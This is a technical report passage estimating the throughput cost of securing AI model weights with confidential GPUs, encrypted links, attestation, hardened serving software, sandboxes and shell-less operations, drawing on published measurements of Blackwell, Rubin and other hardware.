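- MACsec encrypts each Ethernet frame between two neighbouring devices, such as a server and a switch. The switch decrypts the frame and encrypts it again for the next link, so an attacker who controls the switch can read it.
- IPsec encrypts packets from one endpoint to the other. Switches in between see only addresses and encrypted contents.
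- PSP, which Google designed and published, also works from endpoint to endpoint. The network card derives the key for each connection from a master key, so it does not have to store millions of keys.

The protocols add roughly 25 to 60 bytes to each packet. For packets that carry 4,096 bytes of data, that is 0.6 to 1.5% more traffic, regardless of the speed of the link. Whether throughput falls further depends mainly on what does the encrypting. Many data-centre network cards have hardware for it. If the CPU has to do it instead, the cost in processor cores follows from Asad and Grunseid's measurement that one core encrypts at most 13.9 GB/s:

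| Link speed | Data per second | Cores needed at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 12.5 GB/s | 1 |
| 400 Gb/s | 50 GB/s | 4 |
| 800 Gb/s | 100 GB/s | 8 |

These are minimum figures for traffic in one direction. A server with eight 400 Gb/s cards would need 29 cores to encrypt everything it sent at full speed.

Encryption in the card does not hide data from the host. If the card belongs to the host, as it normally does, the confidential VM has to pass its data to the card through shared memory, where the host can read anything the VM has not already encrypted. The developer therefore has to encrypt the data on the CPU, which takes processor time, even if the card could encrypt it with no loss of speed. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* accordingly lists network security outside the protected hardware among the things its confidential containers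 do not cover.

### How TDISP would remove the detour

TDISP lets a confidential VM give a device access to its private memory. The VM first checks the device's identity and configuration. Once it accepts the device, the CPU allows the device direct memory access to the VM's private pages. A companion standard, IDE, encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link in hardware. The driver no longer has to encrypt data on the CPU or stage it in a bounce buffer.

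Nertney and Mandakolathur write that both the CPU and the GPU must support TDISP, and that any PCIe switch between them must let IDE traffic through. For transfers between servers, the network card must support TDISP too. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to become available inside the protected area when the GPU and the network card both support TDISP. The card's own encryption would then also help protect data from the host, because plaintext would pass only between devices that the VM has verified.

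Blackwell GPUs have the hardware for this, according to Nvidia. In an August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP on the B100 and B200 as a future alternative that also needs compatible CPUs, firmware and drivers. Software support has lagged. Nvidia's release notes for driver 580 still describe a bounce buffer for a single protected Blackwell GPU, and Gu and colleagues found the same in release 590. Asad and Grunseid used release 595 in June 2026 and wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

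TDISP would bring the 8 GB transfer back towards 0.16 seconds and should again allow copies that do not block the CPU. It would not restore NVLink multicast, and it may not remove all of the kernel launch delay, because Verma and Drean attribute most of that delay to set-up work before encryption.

### Blackwell racks with 72 GPUs

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 each connect 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs in one rack, with NVLink between all the GPUs. Operators can spread a very large model's experts over the rack without using the network. This makes the racks attractive for frontier models, but their support for confidential computing came later than that of eight-GPU servers and is less clear.

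The difficulty is the CPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode needs an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV, and Grace is neither. NVIDIA's technical introduction to the Rubin platform lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for its successor, Vera. NVIDIA's 2026 performance article names only the RTX Pro 6000 and the HGX B200 and B300, which are built around Intel or AMD CPUs.

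The server manufacturer Supermicro nevertheless advertises confidential VMs on the GB300 NVL72 on its marketing page *Secure AI*. Nvidia's own comparison is better evidence of what its CPU can do, so Supermicro's claim is doubtful unless the software works in a way that neither company describes.

Nvidia announced on 21 October 2026 that it was extending confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to Rubin servers with eight GPUs and x86 CPUs, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google Cloud is extending its support to A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 NVL72. Nvidia also introduced Confidential Bare Metal in the same announcement, which probably explains how a rack without confidential VMs can qualify.

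### What Confidential Bare Metal protects

A bare-metal server runs the customer's operating system directly on the hardware, without a hypervisor. Confidential Bare Metal is for AI developers that rent or install whole servers in someone else's data centre. Sina reports that Confidential Bare Metal combines hardware isolation, attestation and access control, and leaves the developer in control of the software.

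NVIDIA's documentation describes a different trust boundary from that of a confidential VM. The infrastructure owner is not trusted, but "the tenant's host software and administrators remain trusted". If a developer rents a rack from a cloud company, the cloud company's staff should be unable to read the weights, though the developer's own administrators still can.

Confidential Bare Metal puts a whole operating system under administrators' control inside the boundary, so a developer using it for model copies that do internal research would have to meet RAND's SL4 condition on signed and audited code by other means. The planned uses, however, are in commercial deployment. The AI company Cohere intends to build the feature into Model Vault, its model-hosting service.

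Bare metal avoids the slowdown from virtualization, but NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* recommends virtual machines for most work because bare metal costs the most for infrastructure, setting up servers and wiping them before the next user. A developer that keeps the same servers for months would rarely need to wipe them.

The speed of Confidential Bare Metal on a Grace Blackwell rack can't be predicted from measurements on HGX servers. The Grace CPU exchanges data with its GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a direct 900 GB/s connection, whereas an HGX server uses PCIe. The 10 GB/s limit also comes from CPU encryption and staging data in bounce buffers, and a design that trusts the host's software might not need either step.

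### What Vera Rubin adds

The successor to these racks, Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA's product page for confidential computing describes the whole rack as one security domain that includes the GPUs, CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat repeats NVIDIA's claim that the rack encrypts every bus. If it works as described, a protected copy could use up to 72 GPUs instead of eight.

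This would avoid the network for many models that now need it. The rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, so even a 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would fill about a quarter of it. Experts could exchange tokens over NVLink, and prefill and decode could run on different GPUs in the same rack.

Traffic between racks goes through network cards, which carry 1.6 Tb/s, or 200 GB/s, for each Rubin GPU. If protected traffic still had to take a detour at 10 GB/s, 95% of that bandwidth would go unused. Nvidia's descriptions of the protected domain cover GPUs, CPUs and NVLink but do not mention direct transfers to a network card, so Vera Rubin may not have solved this problem.

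The table separates what Nvidia has announced from what researchers have tested in the four Blackwell studies.

| System | Announced protection | Tested in the four studies |
|---|---|---|
| HGX B200 and B300, 8 GPUs | Confidential VMs with up to 8 GPUs | Yes |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72, 72 GPUs | Support announced in October 2026 | No |
| HGX Rubin NVL8, 8 GPUs | Support announced in October 2026 | No |
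| Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | One protected domain for the rack | No |

Vera Rubin is in full production, and manufacturers are shipping it. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" with protection on but adds that results depend on the workload, the platform and the configuration. The listed bandwidth has fallen even without protection. The introduction to the platform listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s over NVLink for each GPU, while the later product page lists 19.2 TB/s and 3 TB/s. The 13% drop in memory bandwidth is larger than most of the losses measured with patched software on Blackwell, so a developer needs measurements from the finished hardware both with and without protection.

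Rubin GPUs are also much faster than Blackwell GPUs, so any fixed delay left in each decode step will reduce throughput by a larger percentage.

### Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium and mixed fleets

Large developers also use chips other than Nvidia GPUs. Google uses its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as GPUs. Protecting the GPU servers is of limited use if the same model also runs on less protected chips.

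Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs inside what Google calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves, to keep users' data out of reach of Google's own staff. This shows that a commercial service can run protected inference on TPUs. Protecting weights is a different goal, however, because a system can hide users' prompts from administrators who can still get the weights another way.

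Amazon's Trainium servers use its Nitro System, in which dedicated cards do most of a conventional hypervisor's work. Amazon states that Nitro gives its operators no way to log in to a server or read a customer's memory. Because Nitro protects data mainly by removing access, it need not use the encrypted detour that slows Nvidia GPUs. Like Confidential Bare Metal, it guards against the owner of the infrastructure, and the customer's own administrators can still log in to the machines they rent.

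Nvidia's percentages do not apply to TPUs or Trainium, which use different software and different links between chips. The percentages depend on Nvidia's driver, its bounce buffers and the way CUDA programs launch kernels. They may not apply to all of Nvidia's own products either. Nvidia now recommends pairing Vera Rubin with racks of Groq 3 LPX, a separate inference chip, for very fast output, but its page on confidential computing names only Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper GPUs. A developer that adopts the pairing would have to establish whether the weights and intermediate results on the LPX racks have the same protection.

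## Loading weights, starting copies and restoring context

A decode step sends only a few kilobytes between the CPU and the GPU, but other operations in a fleet send gigabytes. A fleet has to load all of a model's weights whenever it starts a new copy, replaces one on a failed server, or switches a server to another model. During reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the results of its own attempts at tasks, the running copies receive new weights after every training step. An agent's KV cache may move to main memory while the agent waits for a tool, and then has to return to the GPU.

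All these transfers use the slow encrypted path between the CPU and the GPU. How much output they take from a fleet depends on how often they occur. If protection adds d seconds to each interruption, and a new interruption begins every T seconds, the throughput loss is

L = d / T

As a worked example, suppose a 1,000 GB model fills one server, with 125 GB on each of eight GPUs. The weights are already in main memory, and all eight GPUs load their share at once:

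- with protection, 125 GB / 10 GB/s = 12.5 seconds
- without protection, 125 GB / 55 GB/s = 2.3 seconds

Protection adds about 10 seconds to each loading of the weights. A copy that loads its weights once a day loses 0.01% of its output to this delay. To lose 1%, it would have to reload them every 17 minutes.

### Why one model took 287 seconds to load

Loading a model can take much longer than copying its weights. Yin and Wang used vLLM to load GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 63 GB of weights in 15 files, onto a single GPU. Protection was on in every test.

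| Loader | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 s | 287.4 s |
| Default file format, eight threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s |
| fastsafetensors | 36.3 s | 36.8 s |
| Pool of eight contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s |
| Same pool, opened in advance and closed afterwards | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

Copying 63 GB takes 5.6 seconds at the 11.3 GB/s that a protected B300 can sustain, so the default loader spent nearly all of its 287 seconds on other work. It reads the files, prepares the data and copies it to the GPU mostly one piece at a time. Eight threads can do much of this in parallel. The fastsafetensors loader moves large groups of weights to the GPU first and separates them there, which avoids many small copies.

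The next improvement is to copy through several contexts at once. Eight workers, each with its own context, copy different parts of the model to the GPU, and a fast copy within the GPU then puts the parts where vLLM expects them. But the contexts are slow to create and close. Creating eight took 5.2 seconds and closing them took 3.9. Reserving staging memory took another 0.3, bringing the total to 9.4 seconds. A version that opened new contexts for each file took 254 seconds, hardly better than the default.

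The fastest version sets up the pool before loading begins and closes it after the model is in place. This saved 11.6 seconds on the B300, more than the 9.4 seconds spent on set-up and closing. The contexts still take 5.2 seconds to create, but a server can create them while it fetches the weights from storage.

With protection on, the fastest loader is 34 times as fast as the default. Yin and Wang call this a "34x model-load slowdown", but the ratio measures the improvement in the loader, not how much protection slows loading. They give no loading time without protection. An unprotected B300 would need at least 1.1 seconds to copy 63 GB, so protection can account for at most about 7 of the fastest loader's 8.4 seconds.

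The fastest loader took 8.4 seconds to load 63 GB, a rate of 7.6 GB/s, which is less than one context can sustain. They write that this loader approaches the speed of several processes copying at once, but that speed was 34 GB/s on the B300. Something other than the encrypted path probably still limits the loader, so further software work could make it faster.

### Switching between models

Loading matters most when a server keeps changing models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 20-minute runs on one H100 that served three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The server held one model at a time, so requests for the other two had to wait for a switch.

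Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31% (1 − 1/1.45) to 41% (1 − 1/1.70). Almost all of the loss came from slower loading, because a model processed requests equally fast in both modes once it was on the GPU. With a deadline of 40 seconds per request, the protected server met about 50% of deadlines and the unprotected one about 70%. With 80 seconds, both met more than 90%.

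These losses are an early result for an extreme workload, in which answers were only 50 tokens long and even the unprotected GPU spent less than half its time on inference. The researchers did not use pooled contexts, which might have removed much of the delay. A developer that dedicates each server to one large model would avoid these losses.

### The steps before loading

A protected copy can't load its weights until it has a confidential VM, a set of GPUs and the key to the weights. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports times for the VM and its attestation on a server with AMD CPUs and an H100. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports times for attestation on an Intel server with an H200.

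| Step | Time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Booting a confidential VM | 18.1 s (ordinary VM: 6.5 s) | Bodea and colleagues |
| Attesting the CPU and GPU | 1.2 s | Schambach and colleagues |
| Attesting the platform | 8.3 s | Bodea and colleagues |
| Attesting the model | 15.6 s | Bodea and colleagues |
| Activating a group of GPUs | 10 to 20 s | Yin and Wang |

The 1.2-second figure is a best case. Schambach and colleagues ran the verifier on the same machine, stored Intel's certificates there in advance and skipped some checks that their pre-production system did not support. Bodea and colleagues contacted an attestation service over HTTPS, and their 8.3 seconds is a safer planning figure for a first start. Saved reports can shorten later starts.

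Attesting the model means computing a fingerprint of its files, so the time should grow with the model's size. Bodea and colleagues ran their main tests on an 8-billion-parameter model of about 8.5 GB. If they also timed attestation with that model, they fingerprinted about 0.54 GB per second. At that rate, a 1,000 GB model would take about half an hour. Dividing the files among 64 CPU cores could reduce this to about 30 seconds.

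Checking weights need not slow loading much if the server has already read the files. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reports a median loading time of 6.2 seconds from verified data and 5.6 seconds from an ordinary file path. The 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.90 to 1.30, so the test did not establish a difference. Earlier checks had already read the files, so neither time includes a first read from disk.

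For the 1,000 GB model, a rough estimate of the time that protection adds to each start is:

- 12 seconds for the slower VM boot
- 8 seconds for platform attestation
- 30 seconds for fingerprinting the weights on 64 cores
- 20 seconds for activating the GPUs
- 9 seconds for the pool of contexts
- 10 seconds for the slower copy

The total is about 90 seconds if no steps overlap. This is probably too high for some servers, because a developer could open contexts during another step or might have to activate GPU groups for ordinary VMs too. However, these studies did not time the complete start of a protected copy on eight Blackwell GPUs, and a VM with terabytes of memory may boot more slowly.

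The conclusion does not depend on the exact total. A copy that starts once a week loses 0.015% of its output to a 90-second delay and 0.1% to a ten-minute delay. Across a fleet of 2,000 such copies, the 90-second delay loses about a third of one copy's output. If each copy started every hour, the same delay would lose 2.5% of the fleet's output.

Operators can also avoid some GPU resets. Nvidia's driver normally closes its connection to a GPU when no program is using it. In confidential mode, this destroys the encryption keys, and the GPU accepts a new connection only after a reset that wipes its memory. The *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) therefore advises operators to turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver running. If the serving program crashes, the server can then reload the weights without first resetting the GPU.

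One running copy of the model can serve many agents, so a new agent doesn't always need a new copy. Bodea and colleagues warn that giving each agent its own confidential VM adds prohibitive overhead when agents keep starting other agents. An 18-second boot adds 0.06% to an eight-hour task but 30% to a one-minute task. Protecting the weights does not require these extra VMs, because an agent's tools never need to handle the weights.

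### Fixed groups of GPUs

On a B300 server, the host must activate a partition, a group of GPUs with its own NVLink connections, before a confidential VM can use it. Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions on their server: one with eight GPUs, two with four each, four with two each and eight with a single GPU. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

The fixed sizes can waste more capacity than the delay does. A model that needs three GPUs must take a group of four, which leaves 25% of the group idle. A model that needs five must take all eight, which leaves 37.5% idle. Small models can also block larger ones. If each half of the server holds a two-GPU VM, four GPUs remain free, but a four-GPU VM can't use them because they are split between the two halves.

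A developer can often use the spare GPUs by dividing the model differently, and a model that fills the whole server loses nothing to partitioning. But Yin and Wang also ran into faults in the host's partition software, caused by outdated partition records, and one of them prevented a test of a workload on all eight GPUs. They recommend that operators check the partitions' state before starting a VM.

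### New weights during reinforcement learning

Model copies rarely start, but reinforcement learning can replace their weights many times an hour. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 GB to six running copies after every training step. The copies stop generating during the update, which takes 15 to 18 seconds without confidential computing. Most of that time goes to collecting the weights, converting them and loading them into the serving program. The network could deliver the data to each receiving server in about 0.7 seconds.

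Other software is much faster. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports that its communication library updated the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in 1.2 seconds. The library sent the weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs, with each copy of the model running on 32 inference GPUs. Earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size.

In confidential mode, these transfers would have to go through the CPUs. At 8 bits per weight, each inference GPU in the Kimi test receives at least 31 GB, which would take 3.1 seconds at 10 GB/s. Confidential mode would therefore add about 2 seconds or more to the 1.2-second update.

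For *FlashNext-RL*, the added time depends on how many GPUs share the transfer. The first trainer process sends every layer. If all 260 GB had to leave through one GPU's encrypted path, the transfer would take 26 seconds, but eight GPUs could each send an eighth in about 3.3 seconds. With a hypothetical update every ten minutes, the loss would be 4.2% in the first case and 0.4% in the second:

- one GPU: (26 − 0.7) / 600 = 4.2%
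- eight GPUs: (3.3 − 0.7) / 600 = 0.4%

These estimates leave out the CPU's work encrypting network data and assume that the slower transfer does not overlap with other work. Even so, they show that a developer should redesign its weight updates before turning protection on. The loss could be significant for a system that updates its weights every minute or two, even if the same fleet loses almost nothing when starting new copies.

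### Restoring an agent's context

Agents create a more frequent kind of bulk transfer. A coding agent uses a tool, for example to run tests, then sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added. In the traces that *EfficientAgent* (2026) analyses, the model had already processed 98.1% of all prompt tokens in the previous call. If the server still has the KV cache, the model processes only the other 1.9%.

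*Idleness is Relative* (2026) reports that an agent's waits range from milliseconds for reading a file to minutes for a person's reply. A cache that stays on the GPU during a long wait takes up memory that other requests could use. The server can move the cache to main memory, but *PatchKV* (2026) notes that bringing it back adds to the time to first token.

Yin and Wang measured this delay with a 3-billion-parameter model on a B300. Each request had to restore about 1.2 GB of saved context.

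| Protection | Scheduling | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| off | asynchronous | 405 ms |
| on | asynchronous | 935 ms |
| on | synchronous | 413 ms |

Slower copying explains only a small part of the increase. At the speeds measured on this GPU, copying 1.2 GB takes about 21 milliseconds without protection and 105 with it, which accounts for only about 84 of the 530 milliseconds added. Most likely, the large copies and the small copies for decoding were waiting for one another on the encrypted path. Synchronous scheduling removed most of this competition.

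The 413-millisecond result is better than the copying speeds predict, so some of the copying probably overlapped with other waiting. It comes from a single run with a small model. The test shows that scheduling can cause most of the delay, but a large model may not recover as fully.

### Which context to save

Another remedy is to save less context to main memory. vLLM's default method saved far more than it later reloaded. Yin and Wang changed it to save a block of the KV cache only after it had appeared at least twice. On a protected RTX Pro 6000, this cut the saved data from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and the time to first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

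This policy suits requests that rarely share context, but agents reuse nearly all of theirs. *EfficientAgent* reports that 97.3% of the new cache entries from one call appear again in the next. A rule that saves entries only on their second appearance may therefore force the model to recompute them. In the paper's tests, always applying this rule helped when main memory was too small for the context that agents would soon need, and hurt when it was large enough.

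Protection can also reduce the available memory. NVIDIA warns that a fault in older versions of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines (VMs), requires the host to have twice as much memory as it gives to VMs. A server with 3 TB could therefore give them only 1.5 TB. A newer version of QEMU fixes the fault.

According to *Idleness is Relative*, restoring a long context from main memory is normally several times faster than recomputing it. Protection makes the copy take about five times as long, which could remove that advantage for moderately long contexts. Restoring should still be faster for very long contexts, because the work of recomputing them grows faster than the amount of data to copy.

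Asad and Grunseid advise developers to keep the KV cache on the GPU. They write that slow copies matter only at load time, which is true while every agent's context fits in GPU memory. For the hypothetical model in the previous section, the cache for 32,768 tokens occupies 8 GB. If 100 agents with contexts of that length share a server with 464 GB free for caches, they need 800 GB, so the server must move some contexts to main memory or discard them.

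If each agent makes a call every 30 seconds and must restore its 8 GB of context each time, the server restores about 27 GB per second. That is 3.3 GB/s for each of the eight GPUs, or 33% of the protected path's bandwidth and 6% of the unprotected path's. The protected path could carry this traffic, but saving new context would add to it, and the small copies for decoding would often have to wait.

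Protection adds a modest direct delay for one agent. Restoring an 8 GB cache across eight GPUs takes about 0.08 seconds longer, which adds 82 seconds, or 0.3%, to an eight-hour task with 1,000 tool calls. If the whole cache passes through one GPU's path, the delay is about 0.65 seconds per call, or 2.3% of the task. Agents that call tools every few seconds should therefore keep their context on the GPU, but if an agent waits for minutes between calls, a developer can move its context off the GPU with little effect on total running time.

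## Hardened serving software and restricted operator access

The slowdowns described so far come from the hardware and Nvidia's driver. Hardening a fleet also changes the program that runs the model, how new versions of that program reach the servers, and what staff can do when a server fails. These changes probably add little time to each request. Their larger effects are that faults can take longer to repair and faster versions of the program reach the fleet later.

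### A reference design, step by step

The design by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic consists of a protected program that runs the model, a procedure for encrypting the weights, and a secure environment for building the program. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The developer compiles the serving program, packages it as an image and records the image's fingerprint | When the software changes |
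| Encrypt | The developer encrypts the finished weights, and a key service holds the key | When the model changes |
| Launch | A program on the host starts the protected program and passes it the encrypted weights | At start-up |
| Release the key | The key service checks the attestation report and sends the key | At start-up |
| Load | The protected program decrypts the weights and loads the model | At start-up |
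| Answer | An encrypted request comes in, the model runs, and an encrypted answer goes out | On every request |

Only the last step adds work to each request, and very little. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 KB of text, which takes about 29 microseconds to decrypt at 13.9 GB/s, the limit Asad and Grunseid give for one CPU core. Decrypting 1,000 GB of weights at start-up would take one core about 72 seconds, or 16 cores under 5 seconds.

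The protected program can communicate with the outside only through one channel to the host, which relays data it cannot read. The program contains no secrets of its own, because anyone who obtained its image could extract them. It can therefore load many different models, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed version might not need frequent changes.

The location of the key service affects reliability as well as security. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. A key service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but a copy of the model can start only if it can reach that machine.

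RAND's SL4 effectively requires a key service inside the protected environment. Some protected VMs have no permanent storage, so the service may have to keep the key in the encrypted memory of a VM that never shuts down. If that VM failed and no other VM held the key, no copy of the model could start, so a developer would need several such VMs in different places.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a copy of the model needs the key. If a person has to connect the service each time, an automatic restart overnight has to wait for that person.

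### Builds and releases

Attestation proves that a server runs a particular image, but not that the image is safe. An intruder who controls the build machine could add code that leaks the weights, and the altered image would receive a valid signature. Reproducible builds guard against this by letting two parties compile the same source code separately and check that the results are identical. The compiled program, the container image and the final package all have to be reproducible. If they are not, reviewers can use binary-analysis tools to compare the program with its source.

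Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest starting from an empty container image to keep outside libraries to a minimum, but this is hard to do without losing speed. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang depend on Python, PyTorch and large collections of optimised GPU functions, and a flaw in any of these could expose the weights. A developer could write a much smaller program for its own model, but it might lose some of those optimisations. None of the performance studies compares a minimal serving program with a standard one.

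Every release has a new fingerprint, which the key service must accept before any server can run it. The key service must also reject old releases with known flaws, because an attacker could otherwise start one and exploit its flaws to get the weights. Operators may therefore be unable to fix a faulty release in the usual way, by going back to the previous one.

Restarting servers for a release uses little capacity. If each copy is out of service for five minutes a week, the fleet loses 0.05% of its output. The review before a release can cost more, because the fleet runs older and slower software in the meantime. Suppose, hypothetically, that better software doubles the output of each GPU every year, and that security review delays each release by D days. The fleet's output is then lower by

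1 − 2^(−D/365)

A two-day delay causes a 0.4% loss, and a 14-day delay causes a 2.6% loss, about as much as protection caused for MiniMax-M2.7 with patched software. Only the extra delay counts toward the loss from hardening, since a developer would test its releases anyway.

### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox limits the damage a compromised program can do to the rest of the machine. Containers normally share the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape from its container. gVisor places a second kernel between the program and the real one. This second kernel intercepts system calls, which are the program's requests to do things like read a file or open a connection. Kata Containers instead runs containers in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel.

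According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, ordinary CPU instructions run at full speed in the sandbox, as does access to memory that the program has already mapped. gVisor adds overhead to system calls, network traffic and file operations. An inference server mostly does arithmetic on the GPU, so gVisor should slow it only slightly. On an ordinary server, programs launch GPU kernels mainly by writing to mapped memory, and gVisor does not intercept those writes.

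Other requests to the GPU driver go through a proxy in the sandbox. gVisor's *GPU Support* states that the proxy works with preselected versions of Nvidia's driver, so a developer might have to wait to install a newer driver that improves confidential mode. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes GPU performance as near-native but gives no figures.

Confidential mode could increase gVisor's overhead. Asad and Grunseid found that commands to the GPU System Processor go through a system call. If kernel launches also take that path, which is uncertain, gVisor would intercept every launch. Their vLLM test had about 185 launches per 6.79-millisecond step, so a hypothetical extra 2 microseconds per launch would add 0.37 milliseconds to each step and reduce throughput by about 5%. There seems to be no published test of gVisor with a GPU in confidential mode.

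*Here is a GIFT* (2026) reports the closest measurement of an isolated serving process on a GPU. GIFT keeps one user's data from reaching another user inside a serving program. It tracks how data flows through GPU functions, encrypts tokens and redirects the program's CUDA calls through shared memory. On a server with A800 GPUs, a version of Nvidia's older A100, GIFT reduced maximum throughput by up to 4.1% for a system based on vLLM and up to 2.3% for one based on DistServe, another serving program. Redirecting the CUDA calls accounted for less than 0.5%. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs finish each step sooner, so the same delay would be a larger percentage of the step's time.

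Virtual machines also seem to slow inference very little, which matters for Kata because Kata gives its VM direct access to the GPU. VMware reports that its VMs matched bare metal in the industry benchmark MLPerf Inference v5.1, with models including Llama 3.1-405B and servers with eight H200 or eight Blackwell GPUs. dstack, which makes software for managing GPU workloads, compared a VM with a bare-metal server on one AMD MI300X. They performed equally at moderate concurrency, but the VM was slightly slower at other levels. Both companies benefit from favourable results, and neither tested Kata.

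Kata's support for multi-GPU servers is less certain than its speed. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* lists a limit of one GPU per container, which would exclude most frontier models. Superuser, published by the OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts Kata, describes an extension to several GPUs on Blackwell. A developer that already uses confidential VMs can run Kata's containers inside them, so Kata does not necessarily add the overhead of a second virtualization layer.

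Tests on other kinds of software vary much more:

- Viktorsson, Klein and Tordsson (2020), in *Security-Performance Trade-offs of Kubernetes Container Runtimes*, found that three real applications ran up to five times as fast in ordinary containers as in gVisor or Kata.
- gVisor (2021) published results from the Chinese payments company Ant, where 70% of the applications in gVisor had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%.
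- *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection for healthcare agents, and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. The agents called a model on another service, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the extra connection time was at most 1% of the wait.

The differences are consistent with gVisor's account, in which programs that do little work between system calls slow down the most.

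A sandbox around the whole serving program also gives the weights limited protection, because an attacker who takes over the program already has them and only needs a way to send them out. gVisor's guide makes a similar point about trusted databases, where sandboxing may bring little benefit because an attacker who takes over the database already has the users' data. It may be better to sandbox the parts that never need the weights, such as the code that receives requests and turns text into tokens. The GPU workers would then run outside that sandbox, and most of its overhead would fall on each request instead of each decode step.

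Schambach and colleagues' EnclaveX software manages attestation for a confidential VM and does not intervene in inference. In their tests with Llama 3.1 8B in TensorRT-LLM on an H200, it caused no slowdown beyond that of the confidential VM.

There appears to be no public measurement of a hardened stack that combines confidential computing, a minimal serving program, a sandbox and restricted operator access. Adding up results from separate tests gives only a rough estimate, because the parts could slow one another down, as in the example of gVisor and encrypted launches.

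### One late CPU core can hold up eight GPUs

A 1-millisecond delay on the CPU would be negligible in most software, but it matters in decode because the CPU has to start each step, and a step may last only 5 milliseconds. Splitting the model across GPUs makes the problem worse. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that if one CPU core is 1 millisecond late for an all-reduce across eight GPUs, the other seven GPUs wait for that millisecond too.

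Suppose each GPU's CPU process has a 1% chance of being 1 millisecond late in any step. On one GPU, the average delay is 0.01 milliseconds, or 0.2% of a 5-millisecond step. With eight GPUs, the chance that at least one process is late is

1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%

The average delay is then 0.077 milliseconds, or 1.5% of the step. A sandbox that only occasionally delays a process could therefore slow eight GPUs much more than a test on one GPU would suggest.

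Chung and colleagues measured how a shortage of CPU cores affects a serving program. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on four H100s with 6 cores and with 32. The GPUs' arithmetic time differed by less than 1%, but exchanges between GPUs took 3.47 times as long with 6 cores because GPUs had to wait for others that were running late. Across several models, giving the server plenty of cores reduced the time to first token by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11 compared with the smallest allocation. The tests did not include a sandbox, so they show how a shortage of cores slows serving but not how much delay a sandbox would add.

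Encryption takes CPU time, so hardening makes a shortage of CPU cores more likely. Agents also need CPU time, because the serving program tokenizes the whole conversation again at every call, even when the KV cache already holds its results. In Chung and colleagues' tests with long contexts and large batches, tokenizing took up to about 80% as long as the wait for the first token.

Adding CPU cores is a cheap remedy. Chung and colleagues estimate that 16 extra virtual CPUs would add $0.80 an hour, or about 1.5%, to the $55.04 hourly price of a cloud server with eight H100s. But a developer can't easily add cores to servers it already owns, and more cores roughly halved the longest delays without eliminating them. In vLLM, one process sends instructions to all the GPU workers and can't send more until the slowest has read them. Chung and colleagues found the same arrangement in SGLang and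 TensorRT-LLM.

### Running servers without a shell

Engineers normally investigate a faulty server by opening a shell, a command line that lets them inspect files, memory and running programs. Inside the protected area, an intruder with stolen administrator credentials could use a shell to copy the weights. A hardened fleet therefore has no shell on its production machines, and staff can change those machines only by installing a reviewed release or running a few approved commands.

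The remaining actions, such as accepting a new fingerprint in the key service, require two-person approval, so an intruder has to compromise two people instead of one. Operators may wait a few minutes for approval if an approver is always on duty, but otherwise they may wait until the next working day.

Logs also need limits because they can carry secrets out of the machine. When a program crashes, the operating system can save a copy of its memory for engineers to study. For a serving program, that copy might contain weights, so the developer has to turn off this feature or keep the copy inside the protected area. Either choice makes it harder to find the cause of a crash.

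Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from customers' devices on Apple's own servers, uses most of these restrictions. *Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, 2024) describes servers with no remote shell or interactive debugging tools, even for staff dealing with an outage. The servers also have no general-purpose logging, and only log entries and metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand can leave them. Apple publishes the fingerprint of every production release, and customers' devices send requests only to servers running a published release. Apple built the system to protect users' data, but removing the shell also closes one of the easiest ways to copy weights.

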